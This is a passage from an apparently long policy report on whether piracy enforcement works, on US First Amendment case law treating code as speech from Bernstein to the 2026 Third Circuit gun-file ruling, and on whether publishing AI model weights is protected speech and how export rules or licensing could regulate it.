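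Streaming may explain part of the recovery in traffic, since the traffic figures include legal streams as well as pirated files. If so, piracy stayed low for longer than traffic did. Henrik Pontén of Sweden's Anti-Pirate Bureau gave this explanation to a Swedish newspaper at the time, The Local reported. He had an interest in showing that the law had worked, but Adermon and Liang raised the same possibility. The Local also cited a survey in which 30 per cent of people said they had reduced or stopped downloading from free sources, though people don't always answer honestly about illegal habits.

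When kino.to closed in Germany in 2011, its users had no good legal substitute. Europeans could not yet subscribe to a flat-rate service like the American Netflix, and digital channels had less than 4 per cent of the German home-video market. Users had to choose between another free site and a DVD, and they mostly chose another free site.

Legal streaming has not ended piracy either. Reason cites figures from Muso, a piracy-tracking company, showing that visits to pirate music sites rose by 15 per cent in 2017, when cheap music streaming was widely available. Enforcement and convenient legal services seem to work best together, because people compare the two options and have more reason to choose the legal one when it is good and pirate copies are hard to find. The studies therefore suggest that enforcement can reduce casual copying, though often only for a few months, and that it does more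 when many sources disappear together and users have a legal alternative they like.

### Download sites for models

Most people who run open-weight models themselves get them from a few large download sites, above all Hugging Face. If Hugging Face alone removed a model, its users would probably get it from another site, as the Pirate Bay's users did with films in 2012. If all the large sites removed it together, including the Chinese ones, casual use would probably fall, perhaps by more than film piracy did, because someone who wants help with programming can switch to a model that is nearly as good, often a free one, while someone who wants a particular film has to find that film. News coverage of the ban would tend to increase use by telling people that the model existed and where else to find it. An American government would also have to specify what it expected of download sites and internet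 providers, because after *Cox* it could not assume that copyright law made them responsible for what they knew their customers were doing.

These studies measure the average behaviour of thousands of users, most of whom wanted entertainment and would give up if getting it became a nuisance. They therefore provide little evidence about a small number of people who badly want a banned model. Ten determined people among the 5,000 Germans would hardly have changed the result, whatever they did. Blocking also obstructs film pirates more often than it would obstruct people seeking a model. A film pirate has to find a working site every time he wants to watch something new, so a small inconvenience adds up over a year, whereas someone who wants a model has to get past the block only once.

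## Court challenges to controls on code: from Bernstein to the 2026 gun-file ruling

An American law that stops people from publishing a file may also conflict with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Programmers sued over the encryption rules on this ground in the 1990s, and activists have since summed up the results as "code is speech". The programmers won less than that slogan suggests, since none of the leading appeals-court cases produced a lasting ruling that struck down a control on code.

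Judges distinguish between what the First Amendment covers and what it protects. It covers an activity if the government must justify restricting it, and protects the activity if that justification isn't good enough. For example, it covers a protest march, but a city may still forbid the marchers to use loudspeakers at three in the morning. It does not cover parking a car, so a city can ban parking without any free-speech justification.

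### Snuffle

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle, partly to show that the export rules made no sense. The rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn a file into a short string of characters that nobody can turn back into the file. Programmers use them for tasks such as checking that a file has not changed. Bernstein believed that anyone could easily build an encryption system around an ordinary hash function, and Snuffle showed how. His source code took up fewer than four printed pages. It left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until somebody added one.

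Bernstein described Snuffle in a mathematical paper, in two C programs, and in English instructions that translated the programs almost word for word. He asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish any of these. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence for all three. After Bernstein sued, it said in June 1995 that he could publish the paper, but it kept restricting the programs and the instructions.

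Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled for Bernstein in 1996, and again in 1997 after the Commerce Department had taken over the rules. The government appealed, and in May 1999 the Ninth Circuit upheld her decision by two votes to one.

The government hardly disputed that cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas, but it argued that it was controlling only what the code could make a computer do. Judge Betty Fletcher, writing for the majority, answered that source code cannot control a computer directly and that programmers also write it for people to read. She added that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that officials should not gain the power to censor speech merely because a machine could act on it.

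Fletcher relied on statements from computer scientists about why they write code for one another. Harold Abelson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave the example of square roots. The square root of 2 is the number that gives 2 when multiplied by itself, but knowing this definition is not enough to find it. An ancient method for finding it is to guess a number, divide 2 by the guess, average the result with the guess, and repeat using that average as the next guess. Starting from 1, this gives 1.5 and then about 1.417, close to the true value of 1.414. Abelson wrote this method in about a dozen short lines of code. Fletcher concluded that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations. They can express a method exactly in code, and other researchers can run it to look for weaknesses.

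### Why the licence was unlawful

A rule that makes people get permission before they publish is a prior restraint, and American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. Officials who can refuse permission can silence critics, and people who need permission may censor themselves to please the officials. The Ninth Circuit found evidence of self-censorship in the National Research Council's 1996 report, in which software companies said they had reason to keep quiet about their dissatisfaction with the export process.

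A licence requirement can still be lawful if the law limits officials' discretion and gives applicants the three safeguards set out in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. The encryption rules put almost no limit on discretion, since officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. The rules also lacked at least two of the three safeguards.

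| What *Freedman* requires | What the encryption rules provided |
|---|---|
| The censor decides within a short, fixed time | A 90-day limit, which no longer applied once officials referred an application to the President, and no fixed limit for appeals within the department |
| A court can promptly review a refusal | No court review |
| The censor has to go to court and prove that the speech should be suppressed | The applicant had to seek permission; the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether this safeguard applied |

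Supreme Court justices had disagreed about whether the third safeguard applies to every kind of licence. Fletcher did not need to settle this, since the rules lacked the first two.

Fletcher's reasoning left the government several options. It could have written a licensing rule with clear grounds for refusal, a firm deadline and a right of appeal to a court. It could also have argued, but did not, that publishing Snuffle would cause direct and immediate harm to national security, which can justify even a prior restraint. She did not decide how strictly a court should judge an outright ban without licensing.

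### A narrow ruling, soon withdrawn

Fletcher stressed that the ruling was narrow. She did not hold that all software is expressive and wrote that "much of it surely is not". She expressed no opinion on object code, because Snuffle did not involve any and the court had no evidence that cryptographers used it to express ideas. The court left in place Patel's order, which also covered object code and encryption devices, because the regulations dealt with them together and judges could not rewrite the regulations line by line. But the order barred the government only from applying the rules to Bernstein's own publications.

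Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher's majority opinion but agreed with the dissenter that source code also controls computers and that the First Amendment does not protect this function. He suggested that the Supreme Court might want to take the case.

The dissenter, Judge Thomas Nelson, regarded source code as a tool for building an encryption machine. He thought that academics sometimes show one another source code, but that most people who download encryption code can't read it and only want to keep their messages secret. He therefore considered exporting it closer to conduct than to speech. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unlawful when applied to a scholar's own work, but not that they were unlawful for everybody.

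The majority's opinion lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999, Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Daniel J. Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, withdrew it and announced that a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit would rehear the case. Earlier that month, the White House had said it would relax the rules. The larger panel never ruled because the case became moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute to decide.

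Because the *Bernstein* opinion was withdrawn, it binds no court and did not establish in law that code is speech. Judges may still find its reasoning useful. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) called the opinion "illuminating" but reached a conclusion much less favourable to programmers.

### Junger and Corley

A similar case did produce a ruling that still stands. Peter Junger taught computer law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio and wanted to put encryption programs on his website. According to the ACLU of Ohio's case summary, *Junger v. Daley*, he also worried that the export rules might prevent him from accepting foreign students. The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) records that the Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing encryption code, but would need a licence to export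 an electronic copy if it included controlled software.

The trial judge ruled against Junger in 1998, reasoning that most people want encryption code for what it does and that the code is no different from a device that encrypts messages. The Sixth Circuit reversed in April 2000. It compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. Because programmers use source code the same way, the court held that the First Amendment protects it.

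The court left room for the government to restrict source code. It said the trial judge should apply intermediate scrutiny, the test Judge Richey had used for Phil Karn's encryption disk in 1996. Under that test, the government needs an important aim unrelated to suppressing speech, and must not burden speech more than that aim requires. The test comes from a 1968 Supreme Court case about David O'Brien, who burned his draft card. The Sixth Circuit sent Junger's case back without deciding whether either the old encryption rules or the newly relaxed ones would pass.

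The next important case shows how a government can win under intermediate scrutiny. Eric Corley, the magazine publisher whom the film studios had sued over the DVD-unscrambling program DeCSS, appealed to the Second Circuit in New York. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley*, Judge Newman (2001) noted that the First Amendment's drafters had not been thinking about computers, but nor had they been thinking about radio or films. He went further than Fletcher by treating even object code as speech, since the evidence showed that experienced programmers could read it and a novel written in ones and zeros would still be a novel. He reasoned that a program is still speech even if the reader needs a computer, just as a recipe is still speech even if the cook needs an oven.

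Corley lost anyway. Newman reasoned that the anti-circumvention rule applied to DeCSS because the program could make a computer unscramble a DVD, and that this ability was not speech. The rule therefore had to pass only intermediate scrutiny, and it did. Richey had reasoned similarly about Karn's disk. Both courts treated the code as speech and so required the government to justify its rule, but they still allowed the rule to be enforced.

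It remained unclear how far the anti-circumvention rule could restrict scientific discussion. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* mentions Edward Felten, a professor who had broken software protecting digital music and was threatened with legal action if he presented his findings, and Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer who faced criminal charges. Neither incident led to a definitive ruling on what the law meant.

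### The bank-robbery objection

The legal scholar Orin Kerr criticized the reasoning of *Junger* in a 2000 article, *Are We Overprotecting Code?* The Sixth Circuit had protected source code because it can convey ideas about programming. Kerr objected that almost any act can convey ideas about itself. Robbing a bank is not speech, even though it is the most instructive way to teach someone to rob one. Similarly, a locksmith can learn how a padlock works by taking it apart, but this does not give anyone a free-speech right to sell padlocks.

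Kerr's comparison to bank robbery works better for some kinds of code than for others. A robbery does harm as it happens, but a posted program does none until somebody runs it. Programmers also routinely read source code to learn from it, whereas teaching is not the main purpose of a bank robbery. The objection is weak against Snuffle, which was written for other cryptographers and could not run as published. It is much stronger against finished object code that almost everyone downloads to use rather than to read. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, adopted the objection in 2026 in a case about files for printing guns.

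### Gun files in New Jersey

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns and gun parts. Its best-known design is the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. The company first published such files in 2012 and 2013, and people downloaded them millions of times.

In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue the company unless it stopped publishing the files for people in the state. The company took them off its website and for several months mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards instead. That November, New Jersey made it a crime to give people in the state digital designs that can be used to program a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part, unless they have a gun manufacturer's licence. The company put its files back online in 2020 but screens out unlicensed people in New Jersey.

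Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group whose members wanted the files, argued that all computer code is speech. On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit rejected that argument. Judge Krause wrote for the court that the First Amendment can cover code, but that nobody should assume it does, because code always has a function. "Purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent" falls outside the First Amendment, so the government can restrict it without having to satisfy even intermediate scrutiny.

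Krause observed that a law against distributing ransomware does not violate the freedom of expression of the person who wrote it just because ransomware is code. She thought the musical score in *Junger* was a poor comparison, since composing and playing music are always expressive and a score cannot carry out an inexpressive task by itself. She preferred to compare code with navigation charts. An earlier court had distinguished a book about mushrooms, which expresses ideas, from an aeronautical chart, which it likened to a compass because pilots use it as a technical tool.

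The plaintiffs also argued that the files were information, and that the Supreme Court had treated sharing information as speech. Krause replied that the cases they cited depended on more than the sharing of information. In one, somebody had passed on a secretly recorded telephone call between union leaders so that the recipient could learn what they had said, which was like handing over a pamphlet.

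Courts in the Third Circuit must now decide case by case whether the First Amendment covers a piece of code. They look at five things:

- its technical nature, such as whether it is source code or object code;
- how people use it in practice;
- who is communicating with whom, for instance a programmer with other people or a person with a machine;
- whether its purpose is to perform a task, express an idea or both;
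- what, if anything, it communicates.

Snuffle would probably qualify. It was source code that Bernstein wrote for other cryptographers, who could read and discuss it, and it made a point about the export rules. A compiled copy of Netscape's browser with 128-bit encryption probably would not, because customers used it only to browse the web securely. Cases between these extremes are harder to predict because Krause did not say how to weigh the five considerations, or how much expression is enough when people both read a program and run it.

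Krause also argued that the older cases had never supported the slogan as fully as people assumed. *Bernstein* depended on evidence of how cryptographers used source code. Under *Corley*, a programmer's instructions to a computer are never protected, what a program communicates to an ordinary user is only sometimes protected, and what programmers communicate to one another through code is presumed to be speech. She accepted that *Junger*, by contrast, protected source code because people could use it expressively, whether or not they did.

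### Why the plaintiffs lost

The Third Circuit upheld the trial judge's 2023 dismissal of the case because the plaintiffs had said too little about the gun files for any court to tell whether they are speech.

Their complaint listed many types of file without explaining which ones New Jersey's law prohibited. Some were plain text about federal gun laws, which the state law clearly allows. Others were "files concerning" the Liberator, which, as Krause pointed out, could as easily have contained the pistol's history as instructions for printing it. The complaint distinguished files that are ready for a 3D printer from files that are not, but it did not identify which of the listed files belonged to each group.

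The complaint also did not explain what ideas the files expressed or to whom. It asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value, but American courts disregard assertions made without supporting facts. The trial judge had told the plaintiffs what facts were needed and offered them a chance to add them, but they appealed with the complaint unchanged.

Cody Wilson, who runs Defense Distributed, told Courthouse News that the company had described what it did and that the ruling was "a purposeful evasion of the question". He has a point. The company stated in its complaint that the files don't run anything by themselves, and that making a gun from them takes further software and human judgment. That might distinguish them from a program that starts working at the click of a mouse. But the company could have explained this file by file when the trial judge invited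 it to, so it was at least partly responsible for the question going unanswered.

The title of Everytown Law's *In groundbreaking decision Third Circuit finds no constitutional barrier to regulating distribution* overstates the ruling. Its publisher, a gun-control group, supported New Jersey in the case. The court found no barrier because the complaint was inadequate, so another publisher could raise the question again by describing its files in detail and showing that engineers study and discuss them.

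The ruling nevertheless helps governments, because it changes who must provide evidence first. Under *Junger*, someone who publishes source code can make the government justify its restriction from the start. Under the Third Circuit's approach, the publisher must first present facts showing that the code is expressive, and the case ends if those facts are insufficient. Bernstein could meet such a requirement with statements from several experts, but a hobbyist without a lawyer might not know that he needed them.

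Other courts have begun to use the new approach. Two weeks after the ruling, a federal judge in Florida adopted the five considerations in *CTRLPew v. Chiu*. The judge refused the temporary order that the plaintiffs sought on free-speech grounds, again because they had not supplied enough facts.

### The petition to the Supreme Court

The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case on 10 April 2026. In August the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to take it (No. 26-184). Their lawyers' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026) argues that the federal appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code. Such a split is one of the main reasons the Court agrees to hear a case.

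| Case | Code that the First Amendment covers | What happened to the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| *Bernstein*, Ninth Circuit, 1999 | Source code as cryptographers use it; object code left open | Struck down, but the court withdrew the opinion |
| *Junger*, Sixth Circuit, 2000 | Source code in general | Sent back to the trial judge |
| *Corley*, Second Circuit, 2001 | Source code and object code that convey information to people | Upheld |
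| *Defense Distributed*, Third Circuit, 2026 | Only code shown to have an expressive use | Left in force |

Krause openly rejected the Sixth Circuit's reasoning. According to Blackman and Flores, the Sixth Circuit considers what code does when judging whether a restriction is justified, while the Third Circuit considers it earlier, when deciding whether the restriction needs any free-speech justification. They argue that the Third Circuit considers it too early, because the Supreme Court treats even threats and incitement as speech and then asks when the government may punish them.

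Blackman and Flores are less convincing when they claim a wider consensus. They cite *Corley*, but the Second Circuit also said in that case that some communication through code is not speech. They also cite *Green v. Department of Justice* (2022), in which another appeals court said that every court to consider the issue had agreed that code is speech. Nobody in *Green* disputed the point, so the court did not have to examine it.

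It is also uncertain whether Defense Distributed would win under *Junger*. That case was about source code, and Krause noted that design files may not fit neatly into either source code or object code. Even if a court treated the files as covered speech, the company could still lose, because New Jersey could argue, as the film studios did against Corley, that it restricts them only because of what they make a machine do.

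The petition also raises a dispute over whether the case belongs in Texas or New Jersey. Defense Distributed first sued in Texas, where a judge transferred its claims against New Jersey's attorney general to a New Jersey court in 2021. The Fifth Circuit, which hears appeals from Texas, held in 2022 that the transfer was improper and had the Texas court ask for the claims back, but the New Jersey court refused. If the Supreme Court decides that the case belongs in Texas, it could set aside the Third Circuit's judgment without deciding when code is speech.

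The docket for the Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) shows that New Jersey at first declined to respond to the petition. The Court requested a response on 24 September, which suggests that at least one justice was interested, though the Court turns down most petitions even after such a request. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, and by early December the Court had not announced whether it would take the case. If it declines, people who publish source code in New Jersey will have to show that the code expresses something before they can make the government justify a restriction, a step that publishers in Ohio will still be able to skip.

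## Whether publishing weights is protected speech

As of early December 2026, no American court had decided whether the First Amendment covers the publication of model weights. The Supreme Court could narrow the question if it takes the gun-file case. The Eighth Circuit is reviewing a Minnesota law on AI tools that make fake nude pictures, but Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, expects the outcome to depend on what an AI company must know or intend before it is liable.

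A ban on publishing weights would have to satisfy the First Amendment only if the amendment covers weights. The amendment restricts only American governments, so it would not affect a German or Chinese rule.

### Numbers that nobody writes or reads

In early 2024 a group of civil-liberties organisations and academics cited the rulings on source code to warn the Commerce Department that export controls on published weights might violate the First Amendment. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, replied that the reasoning of those rulings counts against weights. He argued that Bernstein won in the Ninth Circuit because cryptographers used source code to exchange ideas, and that people do not use weights that way.

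Rozenshtein illustrates this with a toy model. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the short program that creates it, but even a skilled engineer could learn nothing by reading its weights. Rozenshtein therefore considers weights closer to object code than to source code.

That June, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024) extended the argument in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, which discussed a California bill, later vetoed by the governor, on the most powerful models. The bill would have required developers either to certify that a model could not help to cause mass casualties or to take precautions against such use. The three professors relied on a Supreme Court test under which an action counts as speech only if someone intends it to convey a particular message and onlookers are likely to understand it. Burning a flag at a protest meets this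 test, but they argue that publishing weights does not, because a training program sets the numbers and nobody can find a message in them. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also treat spreading weights as conduct, but accept that people may have a right to receive what a model writes.

The comparison with object code is less decisive than Rozenshtein suggests. He writes that courts have avoided treating object code as speech, but the Second Circuit did so in *Corley*, because experienced programmers can read it. A court in New York could still rule that weights are not speech, but it would need to rely on the fact that weights are harder to read than object code.

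The flag-burning test is also stricter than some of the Supreme Court's other statements. In 1995 the Court said that the First Amendment unquestionably protects Jackson Pollock's abstract paintings, which convey no particular message. The comparison with model weights is imperfect, because Pollock decided where to throw the paint and no engineer decides the value of an individual weight.

Rozenshtein would protect code only when its expressive role outweighs its functional one. The Third Circuit's 2026 ruling excludes only purely functional code from protection. Weights that people mostly run but sometimes use to communicate could therefore fail Rozenshtein's test and pass the court's.

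### Weights as a collection of other people's speech

The lawyer Michel Paradis (2024) makes the strongest claim for protection in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. Most laws fail strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling aim and to tailor its restriction narrowly to that aim.

Paradis separates the program that runs a model from the weights it uses. The program consists of instructions, which courts often let governments restrict. A language model's weights are data that represent statistical patterns in a huge collection of human writing, and people choose what goes into that collection. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a company engages in expression when it compiles other people's speech, even if it uses software to do so. Paradis reasons that if the original texts are speech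 and selecting them is speech, the resulting weights should be speech too.

He does not extend this claim to models of the game of Go or protein folding, which he would treat like other scientific data.

Paradis answers the objection that weights are unreadable numbers by comparing them to a compact disc. Nobody can read the pits on a disc's surface, but the music on it is still expression. Weights can also carry a point of view. A model trained only on transcripts from the conservative channel Fox News would answer political questions differently from one trained only on transcripts from its liberal rival MSNBC. The Chinese government evidently agrees, since its officials review training data as well as a model's answers.

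The compact disc is a weak comparison because it plays the same song every time, and the musician meant listeners to hear it. The same weights can produce an argument for a policy and then an argument against it. Paradis concedes this difference but sees no existing rule under which it matters.

The Fox News example is better because it shows how a developer could express an opinion through the choice of training data. But it mainly supports protection against rules that target opinions. A rule about whether a model can break into computer networks would treat the Fox and MSNBC models alike. Developers also now train models extensively by trial and error, rewarding whatever works on tasks such as programming. That kind of training is hard to describe as compiling other people's speech.

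How much judgment goes into the training data is partly a question of fact. Paradis points to many academic papers on the subtle choices involved, but Henderson and Lemley think most developers collect whatever they can find. The amount probably varies between models, and a developer that went to court could provide evidence about its own.

In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) uses the same line of cases to argue that the First Amendment protects a developer's choices about training data, the goals it trains into a model, and the model's guardrails. But Barthold's conclusion concerns what models write. A court could protect a model's answers and still let the government restrict the weights that produce them, as Trevino and Nikolich propose.

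### Weights as data and as tools

The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power over both publishing and using open models. Some versions of this argument do not require the developer to be expressing a message.

Weights might count as scientific data, since they are in a sense a compressed record of the training text. Scientists need to share the raw output of a DNA sequencer even though hardly anyone can learn much from it. Rozenshtein replies that people mostly use weights to run a model, not to describe anything.

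In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court wrote that creating and spreading information is speech, which seems to help the other side. But Krause pointed out in the gun-file ruling that the decision did not depend on this remark. The case concerned a law that stopped pharmacies from selling records of doctors' prescriptions to certain buyers. The Court assumed the records might be a mere commodity and still struck down the law, because it aimed to suppress drug companies' marketing.

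Rozenshtein accepts that restricting weights might instead violate the rights of people who want to use the model. He compares this to a video game, which the government could not ban just because it consists of object code. But he argues that most people use hosted models and do not need the weights.

That answer has weakened since 2024. The June 2026 order to Anthropic showed that hosted access can disappear overnight, and someone who needs privacy may have no good hosted alternative. The EFF responded to the order by arguing that freedom of expression requires access to such tools, and that restricting AI models raises the same constitutional concerns as restricting encryption did. But it accepted that the risks of advanced AI might justify limited and evenhanded rules.

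Users' rights matter particularly for Chinese models because a foreign company publishing from abroad generally has no First Amendment rights, but Americans have a right to receive foreign speech. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people return a card to the post office before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. An American who wanted Moonshot's weights could cite that case, but would first have to persuade a court to treat the weights as speech rather than as a functional product.

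Someone might also publish weights as a protest against AI regulation. Rozenshtein accepts that the First Amendment would apply, but expects the government to win, as it did against the man who burned his draft card.

Even if weights are not expressive, free-speech law bars the government from punishing a company for its opinions. A developer could therefore challenge a ban on its weights if it had evidence that officials were retaliating against it for its views. The EFF made this argument after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It attributes the label to Anthropic's public refusal to let its models control fully autonomous weapons or spy on Americans. A court temporarily blocked the sanctions.

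### Protecting the method but not the weights

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably covers the algorithms for training and running a model, because engineers write, read and discuss them. They think it probably does not cover the weights, because nobody discusses trillions of numbers one by one. In a revised version, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, they conclude that the First Amendment may protect algorithms or outputs to some degree without ruling out regulation.

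Under this approach, the government could stop a developer from publishing a model but would struggle to stop its engineers from publishing the method. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat an order against publishing research as a classic prior restraint. The government would then have to prove that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. It failed to meet that standard in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

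The government won such an order in 1979, when a federal judge barred *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter on the subject, so no higher court ruled on the order. A ban covering only weights would avoid this difficulty, but any competitor with enough computing power could use the published method to train a similar model.

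### The same file posted by two people

Applying the Third Circuit's five considerations to identical weights can lead to different answers. Suppose a university researcher trains a model with 7 billion weights to study how models store facts. Her paper reports that a small change to particular weights makes the model generate text placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. (Researchers published a real result of this kind in 2022.) She posts the weights so others can repeat the experiment. A month later, someone anonymously uploads the same file to a torrent site without explanation.

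| What the court considers | The researcher's posting | The anonymous upload |
|---|---|---|
| Technical nature | Numbers for a computer, which nobody can read unaided | The same |
| How people use it | Scientists repeat and extend her experiments; other people just run the model | People run the model |
| Who communicates with whom | A scientist with other scientists | An unknown person with anyone who wants the file |
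| Purpose | To let readers check her findings, as well as to share a working model | To share a working model |
| What it communicates | Evidence for a claim about these particular weights | Nothing, as far as a court can tell |

The researcher has a good chance of showing that the First Amendment covers her posting, but the uploader would probably lose. The researcher's paper discusses specific weights, and her colleagues need the file to test her claims, much as cryptographers needed Bernstein's code. Her complaint would have to state these facts, because Defense Distributed lost by leaving the equivalent facts about its gun files out of its complaint.

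Other courts might treat the two postings alike. The ruling in *Junger* did not depend on how people actually used the source code, so a judge who extended it to weights would cover both postings, though no judge would have to extend it.

A government worried about the model could not simply exempt the researcher, because anyone could download the file from her page. It could argue that she should send the weights only to scientists who ask for them. Meta tried this with LLaMA, and the weights leaked in about a week.

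Commercial releases are harder to classify. Large developers often publish a technical report with their weights, and some outside researchers study the weights, but most users only want a working model. If a report were enough to secure protection, every developer would attach one. A court would probably want evidence that scientists use the weights to check or extend the report.

### Reading concepts out of a model

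When Salib and colleagues wrote in 2024, leading experts had needed months and a great deal of computing power to begin to understand one medium-sized model. In May of that year, Anthropic researchers had found a pattern inside one of the company's models that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened it, the model brought up the bridge in answers to unrelated questions.

Such research shows that people can discover information in a model, but that does not make the weights a message. Nobody at Anthropic had put the bridge pattern there to communicate anything. A virus is not speech just because a biologist can learn a great deal from it. The researchers also found the pattern by running the model and analysing the intermediate results, which is quite different from reading code.

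The research does strengthen the claim of people who exchange weights in order to study them. It gives them something specific to discuss and weakens the argument that weights are useful only for running a model. It would matter most in the Second Circuit, where the court treated the readability of object code as a reason to protect it. If engineers could one day inspect a model's weights and explain to one another how the model plans a cyberattack, the comparison with object code would begin to favour protection.

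### What the government could still restrict

Even if courts decided that the First Amendment covers weights, the government could restrict them with a good enough reason. How strong that reason must be depends largely on whether the rule is content-neutral. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to a content-neutral rule, such as a limit on the volume of loudspeakers, and the more demanding strict scrutiny to a rule that depends on content, such as a ban on playing political speeches through loudspeakers.

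Salib and colleagues think a safety rule for weights would be content-neutral, because it would restrict models based on what they enable people to do. They compare it to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it also stops protesters from burning effigies. Mark and Scher are less sure, because a safety test may check whether a model will write instructions for a biological weapon, and a court could decide that a rule based on such a test targets the content of the text. A test of whether a model can break into a practice network would be easier to defend as content-neutral, because it measures an action.

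A restriction on publishing weights could survive strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist groups. The government did not have to prove that the groups were planning an imminent attack. Mark and Scher think this reasoning would better support a restriction based on the threat of biological weapons than one based on the more abstract fear of losing control of AI.

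Under intermediate scrutiny, preventing mass casualties would easily count as an important aim, and most disputes would be about whether the rule was broader than necessary. A requirement to test only the most capable models before release would have a good chance of being upheld. A ban on publishing any weights at all would be much harder to defend, because it would cover small models that pose little danger. Salib and colleagues also expect a court to reject a rule under which officials refused every safety certificate without reading it, or deliberately set a standard that no developer could meet. They agree that a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government would be unconstitutional.

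The government may also have to show that its rule would work. In a 1994 case about cable television, the Supreme Court said the government must show that the harm is real and that the rule would directly and materially reduce it. A developer could argue that banning its weights would achieve nothing if equally capable Chinese weights were easy to download. Judges rejected similar arguments about Karn's encryption disk and DeCSS, so this one might fail too. Still, evidence that a control would cause delay or reduce use would help the government in court.

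### A licence designed to survive a challenge

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. That is sensible because, without them, a court that decided weights are speech could strike down the whole system in the first lawsuit.

Suppose Congress required developers to obtain a licence before publishing the weights of any model above a certain level of ability. The law would be less vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge if it included the safeguards from *Freedman v. Maryland* and did not give officials open-ended discretion.

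| Safeguard | Licence likely to fail | Licence that could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Clear grounds for refusal | Officials may refuse whenever release would harm national security or foreign policy | Officials may refuse only if the model exceeds stated limits on specified tests |
| A prompt decision | The deadline disappears if officials refer the application to the President | Officials must decide within 30 days |
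| Court review | No court can reconsider the refusal | A judge rules within a few weeks, examining secret evidence in private if necessary |
| Burden of proof | The developer must sue and prove that the model is safe | The government must go to court and prove that the model exceeds the limits |

Officials could publish the limits but keep the exact test questions secret, since developers might otherwise train their models on them. The 30 days would match the period for which the government already asks companies to submit models voluntarily before release.

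The developer would have to wait while the judge decided, because nobody can recall weights once they are public. *Freedman* allows this if the wait is short and only preserves the existing situation. This irreversibility is a stronger reason for a brief delay than film censors had, because the public could see an objectionable film without serious harm.

Mark and Scher point out that a neutral permit system, like one for a public park, does not need all of these safeguards. But the 2002 Supreme Court decision they rely on required clear standards and effective court review, so Congress would gain little by leaving those out.

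Current export law is weakest on court review. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind the Commerce Department's export rules, exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. If the department refused a developer a licence, the developer could still argue that the department had violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers, but could not use the ordinary procedure to argue that officials had misjudged the model or ignored evidence. If weights are covered speech, a licence requirement under this statute would have much the same defect that the Ninth Circuit found in the encryption rules.

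The June 2026 order to Anthropic fell even further short of these safeguards, although it concerned hosted models. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, and nobody publicly disclosed a specific threat. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, but only with mandatory disclosures and access to the courts.

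The agency would need legal authority as well as good procedure. Mark and Scher expect a licensing system to need a new act of Congress, because the Supreme Court requires clear permission from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic and political importance. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, likewise concludes that the Court's rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. A new statute could give the agency this authority and restore court review, but Mark and Scher warn that the usual procedures for writing detailed rules may be too slow to keep up with AI.

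## Export rules applied to AI models since 2025

The US government has twice applied export controls to AI models, but neither attempt tested whether the government can control published weights. A January 2025 rule covered weights but exempted published ones, and the government dropped the rule before companies had to comply. A June 2026 order covered two hosted models whose weights Anthropic had never published.

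### A licence for secret weights

In the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department added model weights to its list of controlled technology. Most of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) dealt with advanced chips, but it also created an entry, numbered 4E091, for the weights of the most capable models. (The bureau is the old Bureau of Export Administration under a new name.)

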